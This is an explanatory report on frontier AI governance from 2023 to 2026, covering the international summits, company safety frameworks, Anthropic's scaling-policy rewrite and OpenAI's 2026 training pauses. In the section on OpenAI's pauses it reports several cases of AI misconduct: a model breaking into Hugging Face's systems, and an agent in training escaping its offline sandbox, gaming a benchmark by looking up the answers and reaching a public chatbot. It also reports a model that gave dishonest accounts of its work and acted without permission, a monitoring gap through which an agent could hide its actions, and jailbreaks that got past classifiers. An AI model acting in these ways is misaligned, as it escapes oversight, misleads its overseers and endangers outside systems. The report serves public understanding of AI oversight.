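South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration that put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Ministers then signed a separate statement in which, according to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris. Such a threshold might concern a model's ability to evade human oversight or to help someone acquire biological weapons.

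The companies' promises at Seoul went further than anything the governments signed. Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, making twenty. They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, has the eight commitments in full. The companies undertook to:

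1. assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and use, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close their models are to crossing them
3. explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds, including by securing unreleased model weights
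4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue to develop and deploy it only if the remaining risk would stay below that threshold
5. keep investing in their ability to do all of this
6. follow the first five commitments, and assign people and sufficient resources to them
7. publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments
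8. explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it

The fourth commitment contains the strongest promise of the period. Companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would choose "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The White House promises had required tests but did not require companies to act on bad results. Schuett and colleagues noted the same gap in 2023.

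The Seoul commitments still left the hardest decisions to the companies. Each company set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed one. The companies also said that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would publish any changes and the reasons for them.

The Seoul commitments also extended the previous year's White House promises to more companies, including some from South Korea, China, France and the United Arab Emirates. A paragraph before the eight new commitments summarizes all the old ones, from red-teaming to working on the world's greatest challenges.

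### Who published a framework

The promise to publish a safety policy was the easiest to check, because it had a deadline and a visible result. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit. METR still counted twelve in December: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

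The other eight signatories had missed the deadline by at least ten months. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, use the same count and note that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, two of the eight published other documents. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

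The latest count that covers all twenty companies is for December 2025. The Future of Life Institute has newer evidence on seven of them, up to 3 June 2026. Five of the seven had published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had not. The institute's 2025 assessment had credited Z.ai with a published framework that METR's lists never included, so the count depends partly on what one accepts as a framework.

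A published framework may still leave out all or part of the main promise "not to develop or deploy". In METR's December comparison, nine of the twelve policies gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories had policies that gave both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

By July 2026, four of those six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. In some cases, they made a pause depend on what competitors did. The institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft. The Seoul text lets a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons, so a company could argue that abandoning its promise to stop did not break the commitments. This makes the promise much weaker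 than it sounds, because a company is most likely to want to change its approach when stopping would be expensive.

### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

After Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, the summits' names no longer included the word "safety". South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit.

The main change in tone came at the Paris summit in February 2025. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement did not include the shared risk thresholds that ministers had promised at Seoul. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the biggest risk could be missing out. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity"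 and asked for more urgency.

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi produced a much less specific declaration, which far more countries endorsed. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations had endorsed it when the summit closed. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) put the total at 89 countries and the European Union. Secure and trusted AI is only one of the declaration's seven themes, which also include skills, wider access to AI, scientific discovery and economic growth. The declaration refers to several voluntary initiatives but contains no concrete commitments.

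The company promises changed in the same way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and several Indian companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first, as the consultancy The Asia Group describes it, was to better measure how people use AI in the economy. The second was to test models better across languages and cultures. Fortune (2026) called them "a pair of safety commitments", but the meaning of "safety" had changed. The commitments could be useful, but they would not stop a dangerous model. On the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains.

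Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the priorities as using AI for prosperity and progress and promoting its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the Swiss government also wants to establish stable processes for international talks on AI. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028.

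The gaps between summits are getting longer. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, Paris about nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. If Amodei's 2023 estimate of how fast AI systems grow is even roughly right, the technology now changes much more between summits than it did at the start.

### How the summits did on the four tests

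The summits were most successful at getting signatures, which came from nearly every leading Western developer and eventually from about ninety countries. But a text with no penalties and few duties is easy to sign, so the signatures are weak evidence that the summits succeeded in other ways.

Companies and governments were better at keeping specific promises than vague ones. The twenty companies at Seoul promised to publish a framework by a set date, and twelve had published one by December 2025. Three of the four developers at Bletchley were slow to give the access they had promised, and the ministers who promised shared thresholds had none to present in Paris.

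Only some of the results have lasted. The summits have continued, with hosts lined up to 2028, but they have mostly moved away from their original subject, and four leading companies have weakened the strongest promise from Seoul. Safety frameworks are now more likely to last because lawmakers took up the idea. Zhang and colleagues show that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all now call for them.

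On risk, the best evidence that the summits changed anything is when companies published their safety frameworks. METR's first comparison of these, in August 2024, covered three. The count had risen to twelve by March 2025, just after the Seoul deadline, and was still twelve in December. This is roughly what one would expect if the deadline caused the increase. Companies may also have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but that would not explain why the growth stopped in March.

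The Seoul deadline probably had little effect on risk. The three policies METR examined in 2024 belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies most likely to build a dangerous model first. Anthropic had adopted its policy eight months before the Seoul summit. The deadline mainly led companies with less advanced models to adopt policies, and several signatories that make capable models in China and France missed it.

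Defenders of the summits can reasonably say that norms matter even before they are binding. By the time legislators in the EU and California required safety frameworks, companies on three continents had already agreed to write them, which must have made it harder to call the requirement impractical. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed their own safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release. It is uncertain how much of this came from the Seoul summit, because Anthropic and METR had proposed frameworks in September 2023, and legislators could have taken the idea directly from them.

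The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is a stronger point in the summits' favour. Led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it brings together the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. At Seoul, states resolved to support further editions, which the UK government described as a way to give policymakers a shared, science-based understanding of frontier risks. The report has continued even though the summits' subject has changed. The February 2026 edition, published in the same month as the New Delhi summit, covers company safety frameworks and finds technical safeguards imperfect, according to AI Insights Hub's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Provides Evidence-Based Overview of GPAI Risks*. The report gives governments that disagree about policy the same evidence to start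 from, but there is little sign so far that it has changed what any of them does.

The opposing case is that the summits have become trade events with a safety theme, and this describes New Delhi fairly well. Its declaration had about three times as many signatories as Bletchley's and less content about catastrophe. Countries that will never build a frontier model have good reasons to care about access, jobs and languages, so the wider agenda was not simply a retreat. But the bet's backers wanted to reduce extreme risks, and a small meeting that set twenty companies one checkable task did more for that purpose than New Delhi, where ninety governments were asked to do almost nothing.

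A regular meeting that includes both the United States and China may yet become more useful. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed keeping open the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all three made their support conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that others could verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it could end. Neither of the priorities that Switzerland announced for Geneva in August 2026 mentions the question.

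## Company scaling policies, 2023 to 2026

Scaling policies were meant to specify in advance what a company would do if a test went badly, which the White House promises had not done. Anthropic adopted the first one on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies promised to write similar policies.

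### How a scaling policy works

In Anthropic's first version, the if-then commitments fitted together like this:

1. The company names a dangerous ability. Anthropic's main example was giving substantial help to someone trying to cause a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
2. It tests for that ability on a schedule. Anthropic promised to test whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so some tests take place while the model is still in training.
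3. It decides beforehand what counts as crossing a threshold. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), an idea it borrowed from the biosafety levels of laboratories, and placed its own models of 2023 at ASL-2.
4. It attaches safeguards to each threshold. For an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals could steal the weights, and expensive for a state to do so. It also had to make the model hard to misuse.
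5. If the safeguards are not ready, the company stops training the model or delays its release until they are.

Suppose a model reaches the danger threshold on a biological weapons test halfway through training, and the security team needs four more months to finish its work. The company must then pause training for four months, whatever its rivals are doing. Because a pause would be expensive, the company has a strong reason to start on security early. If it does, it may never have to pause.

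Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined in 2023 and promised to define it by the time its models reached ASL-3. It also allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent, provided it consulted governments first and acted publicly. METR, which had developed the general idea of scaling policies with Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, suggested a broader exception. A developer that had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, could keep going if it told its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

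Anthropic could also revise the policy, which critics worried about at the time. That power eventually mattered more than the emergency clause.

### The dispute of 2023

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the new policies in an October 2023 post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a scaling policy set conditions for stopping and resuming, while campaigners for an immediate pause had trouble saying what would end it. He expected the policies to do most of their good by becoming law. Karnofsky argued that people who thought AI was still fairly safe would refuse to stop now but might agree to stop under stated conditions. He thought such a consensus would make good regulation easier to pass.

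Simeon Campos, of the French nonprofit SaferAI, replied with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. In established risk management, someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, then estimates the probability and size of each harm and shows that the total stays below the limit. Anthropic's thresholds contained no such numbers, so outsiders could not tell how much risk the company would accept. Campos also worried that the word "responsible" would persuade governments to leave the matter to companies.

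Others doubted that the promise to pause would ever have any effect. The ASL-3 security requirements were demanding, but a rich company could meet them by spending money, and the doubters found it hard to imagine that Anthropic would want to continue and be unable to. They were right about ASL-3, whose protections Anthropic activated in May 2025 without having to pause, but ASL-4 turned out differently.

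### Karnofsky's account of what the policy achieved

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3, Karnofsky published *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a long assessment of the old policy. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, had pushed for the change since February 2025, and led the rewrite. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He therefore had an incentive to describe the old policy as flawed and the new one as an improvement. But unlike outside critics, he had seen the old policy at work from inside the company, and some of what he reported is embarrassing to Anthropic.

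Karnofsky listed three original goals for the policies: to force companies to work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to help people agree on which AI risks were real and what to do about them. He wrote that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal, although many people assumed it was.

#### Jailbreaks

His best evidence for the first goal concerns jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models became harder to jailbreak for help with biological weapons than they would have been without something very like the policy. Researchers prioritized "constitutional classifiers", separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs, largely because the policy created pressure for them. Other departments then had to put the classifiers into products, deal with customers whose harmless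 requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and get the cloud companies that resell the models to run the same protections. Karnofsky thinks many of these people had other priorities and would not have done this work without a publicly declared goal. He is unsure whether the work deserved so much of the company's energy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought anyone could get around the safeguards of basically any model with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay a serious attacker. His example turned out to be a recipe for the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, but Anthropic's classifiers at the time covered only biological weapons. A member of the team that produced the recipe confirmed this, but added that the team later got past the biological filters too, with roughly 40 person-hours of work. The team reported the flaw and Anthropic fixed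 it. Habryka accepted that he might be wrong.

Forty hours of work by specialists is a real obstacle to a lone amateur, the kind of attacker ASL-3 mainly addressed, but it would not stop an organised group for long. Still, this is among the better evidence that any of the bets reduced risk, because it includes a named safeguard, a mechanism and an insider's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, though that insider helped to invent the policy.

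#### Security

Karnofsky calls the security results mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire and build faster, which he thinks was good. It also drew effort towards protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data can leave the company's network at once, since weights are very large files. He worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack.

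Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some believed it had to stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought such insiders were outside its scope, in which case Anthropic could probably have met the standard without the new network controls. A company will struggle to show outsiders that it has met its own standard if its staff disagree about what the standard requires.

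#### The next threshold

The old policy gave few details about ASL-4, but most people understood it to require protection against state hacking programmes. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it that fast without pausing or nearly pausing development, potentially for years. He cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest security level it defined was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

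Habryka had said for years that no AI company could keep out state hackers without crippling its work, and that Anthropic would rewrite the ASL-4 standard before having to meet it. By his account, Anthropic employees told him he did not understand security. He was right about the rewrite, which bears on what people could have foreseen in 2023.

According to Karnofsky, having an unreachable target had two effects. First, the urgency that had driven ASL-3 disappeared, because the only choices seemed to be long shots or ordinary gradual improvement. Second, it put pressure on the testing, because if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, the policy would require a pause that could do the company great harm with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards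 were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) points out the same incentive, which could give the public a misleading picture of the risk. The flaw is more in the policy's design than in the people applying it. A stronger penalty for a bad test result makes it more tempting to interpret the result generously, and under the first policy the company that faced the penalty also interpreted the results. Giving outside auditors the final say would have removed much of the temptation, though it would not have made ASL-4 security easier to achieve.

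### The grey zone

The first policies were based on the assumption that a company would find clear evidence of danger. The company would then stop or invoke its escape clause, and either way the evidence would help persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks this assumption was a mistake. He describes a "grey zone", which may be very wide, where a company can no longer show that risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high.

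Karnofsky uses ASL-3 as his example. Anthropic turned on these protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model would not significantly help someone build a biological weapon. More than nine months later, after much further work that included a well-funded randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the policy had required a pause in May 2025, Anthropic would have stopped for a danger it could not demonstrate. He expects that people would have seen this as raising a false alarm, and that rival companies would have found it easier to raise money and hire.

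This was a problem for the 2024 plan, which relied on dangerous-capability tests both to determine when companies should stop and to alarm politicians. Test results in the grey zone are alarming enough to trigger a burdensome commitment but too ambiguous to persuade legislators.

One reply is that a company in the grey zone should stop without waiting for proof of danger. Makers of medicines and aircraft already have to show regulators that a product is safe before they can sell it. Karnofsky accepts much of this for the industry as a whole, and would like governments to require something similar from every frontier developer. He rejects it for a single company acting alone, because he thinks less careful developers would carry on. The disagreement is therefore about what rivals and governments would do if one leading company stopped. Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could be right in some future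 circumstances, but he has little confidence that anyone can specify them in advance.

### What version 3 removed and added

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to keep what had worked, fix what had not, and be more open about its decisions. The largest change was that Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back its models until it had reduced their risk to an acceptable level, regardless of what other developers did. It argued that the danger to the world depends on all developers, and that if one stopped while the rest went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Version 3.1 followed on 2 April.

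The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections, or better ones | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous by using or stealing the model |
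| A model can significantly help expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the likeliest threats | Make the same case for well-funded groups, probably with the second-highest of RAND's five security levels |
| AI systems have enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage, for example inside an AI company | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong case that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
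| AI systems can do the work of large, top-tier research teams, or speed it up dramatically | Fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, examine the models' behaviour, and get an outside review | Make a strong case that neither state-backed users, nor insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic defined the last threshold most precisely. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity,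 because twice as much research does not necessarily bring twice as much progress.

Anthropic also added two kinds of document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a Risk Report. In the roadmap, it sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and it grades itself on them. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and says they are not hard commitments. In a Risk Report, it assesses how dangerous its current models are, including those that only its own staff use, and explains why it thinks the benefits of training or releasing them justify the risk. Outside review of these reports becomes compulsory only at the research-automation threshold. Karnofsky said Anthropic meant to start outside review earlier, but did not want to be bound to a process that nobody had much experience with. A reviewer who was both independent and expert might also be hard to find.

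Some of the old conditional promises remain in a weaker form. Anthropic says it will follow the industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Karnofsky expects this to have little effect for now, because companies know little about each other's safeguards. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

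Karnofsky hopes that missing a public goal will embarrass managers enough that they get the work done. He compares this to a runner who does better by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. The theory is reasonable, and the work on jailbreaks gives it some support. But at the time of that work, missing the goal could have led to a pause, so it can't show that embarrassment alone is enough.

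### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. He cited a 2023 exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear, that the critic had evidently not read the document, and that such criticism was lazy. Habryka thinks Anthropic broke a meaningful promise when it switched from if-then commitments to public goals. He argued that a commitment the company can rewrite whenever it likes is not a commitment, and that Anthropic should have said so at the time.

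Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. He noted that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made those commitments.

Karnofsky replied that he had always thought of the first policy as a draft. Other large projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and he would never have agreed that only the details of this one could change. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. When people said that others had relied on it, even in choosing their careers, he answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He asked people to judge the new policy on its merits. He also opposed keeping the old policy until the last moment and then invoking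 its escape clause, because he thought this would teach other companies that they could drop such promises as soon as they became inconvenient, without alarming anyone.

Hubinger said in his defense that he had only been answering a complaint that the text was unclear, and that the text had been clear. He added that his case for scaling policies had always depended on their becoming law, which he now thought extremely unlikely, so people should expect less from the policies.

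Habryka's account of what Anthropic had promised is the stronger one. When the company loosened the policy in October 2024, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still reaffirmed the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.1 describes the old policy as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The old policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it, but a reader would naturally have taken that as permission to improve the safeguards, and Anthropic's staff encouraged that reading. The new policy isn't necessarily worse, because a company can break a promise for good reasons, and Karnofsky's evidence about distorted testing is a serious reason.

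The promise also affected where other people put their effort. Habryka guessed that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had gone into building tests and then tying commitments to them. Other readers thought this too high. They pointed to continuing work on misalignment and said that the testing organisations METR and Apollo had changed course at least a year earlier. Someone responsible for hiring at METR said that only two or three of its staff had previously held full-time jobs in technical safety research. Another reader responded by listing fourteen who had been involved in the field for years, but nobody produced a proper count.

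Habryka would have preferred that effort to go into asking governments directly to limit AI development. Karnofsky answered that he had seen almost no political support for such limits, and that the past three years had been even more disappointing for the campaign for an immediate pause. Neither can show what would have happened if the field had taken the other approach.

Scaling policies served Karnofsky's second goal, a trial run for regulation, better than Hubinger's pessimism suggests. A good part of the frontier AI legislation passed so far requires companies to have some such policy. But as Karnofsky concedes, no law has come close to requiring a pause or any especially ambitious safeguard. He has concluded that legislators will readily require practices that companies already follow, but seldom ones that no company has adopted yet.

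### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's policy has a simpler structure. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" threshold, for models that could open up new ones. OpenAI put other dangers, including models that deliberately underperform on tests, into a research category until it could measure them better.

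Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High capability threshold needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly discloses the change. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers OpenAI's legal duties in California and the European Union.

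Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research by AI systems and, since September 2025, harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one, then before release the company reviews a written argument that the safeguards are sufficient. The September 2025 version extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. In February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did.

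The two policies differ mainly in how they treat a model that nobody outside the company can use. OpenAI's Critical level gives a direct reason to restrict or halt development, while Google DeepMind's reviews depend more on how a model is used. The policies are much alike on the question that divided Habryka and Karnofsky, since both allow the company to respond to less careful rivals. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that four companies, including these two, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

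### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Two months after that judgement, OpenAI voluntarily stopped training its most capable models. This is the closest thing so far to the pause that the 2023 policies described.

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August, it decided that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards for good results, on its latest models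 intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

The second and broader pause followed an incident on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes an AI agent in training that had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web with no live connection. When its search tool returned nothing useful, the agent tried and failed to query other search engines with code it wrote. It guessed that the question came from a test called BrowseComp and searched the stored web for the answers. It also reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

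During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with live internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

#### Whether the written policy caused the pause

The Preparedness Framework probably had some influence in August. Because OpenAI believed Astra might be Critical, it demanded the strictest security for work on that model and monitored every use of it with tools, as the framework required. In this respect, the if-then commitment worked more or less as its designers intended. But OpenAI imposed the first restrictions immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. The company gave both the break-in and its concern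 about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

The September pause had an even weaker link to capability thresholds. OpenAI said the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls, and that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. It did not say that a model had crossed a threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If an important assumption proves false, the argument no longer holds and the work has to stop. This mechanism is separate from capability thresholds, and OpenAI had not finished writing the rules for it.

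The incident probably caused the September pause, rather than the written policy. The framework may have made the decision easier, since OpenAI's leaders had already accepted in principle that some models need safeguards during training. But one of the company's agents had just escaped onto the internet, two months after another had broken into someone else's systems. The company had enough reasons to stop without any policy, including its legal exposure and its reputation.

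The pause complicates Karnofsky's argument. In February he had written that he did not believe any frontier company would pause alone, by a significant amount, because of a policy like this. Strictly speaking he was right, since the policy was not the cause and the pause lasted less than two weeks. But OpenAI did stop without waiting for its rivals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI capabilities, reports that OpenAI later said the choice had hurt it competitively and that it had stopped without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. The same article reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. Short pauses by a single company turned out to be more feasible than either side of the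 argument had assumed, but no company has yet tried a long one.

#### Safety cases

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argued for requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they could not yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

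The guidelines go further than the Preparedness Framework on who can stop a training run. As the journalist Bu Shuqing explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), the team in charge writes the safety case, and someone from another team writes a dissenting report on its weaknesses. The case goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, training stops automatically. Staff must also have a plan for halting every affected run when a new problem undermines the case. These rules address the grey zone quite directly, because the training team has to justify going ahead and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, although the people who judge the case still work for OpenAI.

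By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's explanation that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to continue a task without permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated the decision as fairly routine because users would not have liked the model. OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold the model back, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do if the two conflicted.

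The September safety case also depended on its two assumptions, one of which concerned monitoring. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their trial review of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several weaknesses. An agent could have used one of them to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards in use, but they had not checked the fixes.

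### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's new approach was tested in a similar way the same month. The company had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR examined the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October.

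METR thought the conclusion was probably correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

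Anthropic had partly anticipated this. In its policy, it accepts that the first safety arguments for the sabotage threshold may rely heavily on what models can't do, and it expects later ones to need evidence about monitoring and the models' tendencies. Arguments based on what models can't do get weaker with every new model, but METR's review implies that Anthropic still had little of the other evidence.

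The review is nonetheless a point in favour of version 3. An outside organisation saw confidential material, disagreed in public with much of the company's reasoning, and gave readers a better idea of the danger than Anthropic's own report. Under the old policy, admitting a higher risk could have forced Anthropic to stop, so it had more reason to avoid such scrutiny than it does now. If METR's next review concludes that the risk is high, Anthropic will have to explain itself in writing, but it has not promised to stop unless its competitors do.

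## Rules triggered by training compute, 2023 to 2026

A law can bind every leading developer at once, which no company policy can do. But lawmakers need a definition of those developers that leaves out universities and small start-ups. In Washington, Brussels and California, they mostly used training compute, although experts in 2023 had shown little enthusiasm for registering large training runs.

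### Why lawmakers chose compute

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but computing power depends on chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference makes computing power easier to govern. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. A government can stop someone from getting the chips, and a few companies dominate the most important steps in making them. Officials can also count the operations used in training, which is much easier than judging the quality of an algorithm.

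*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a regulator can verify the figure afterwards. A training run near the frontier costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares academics and small companies without a written exemption.

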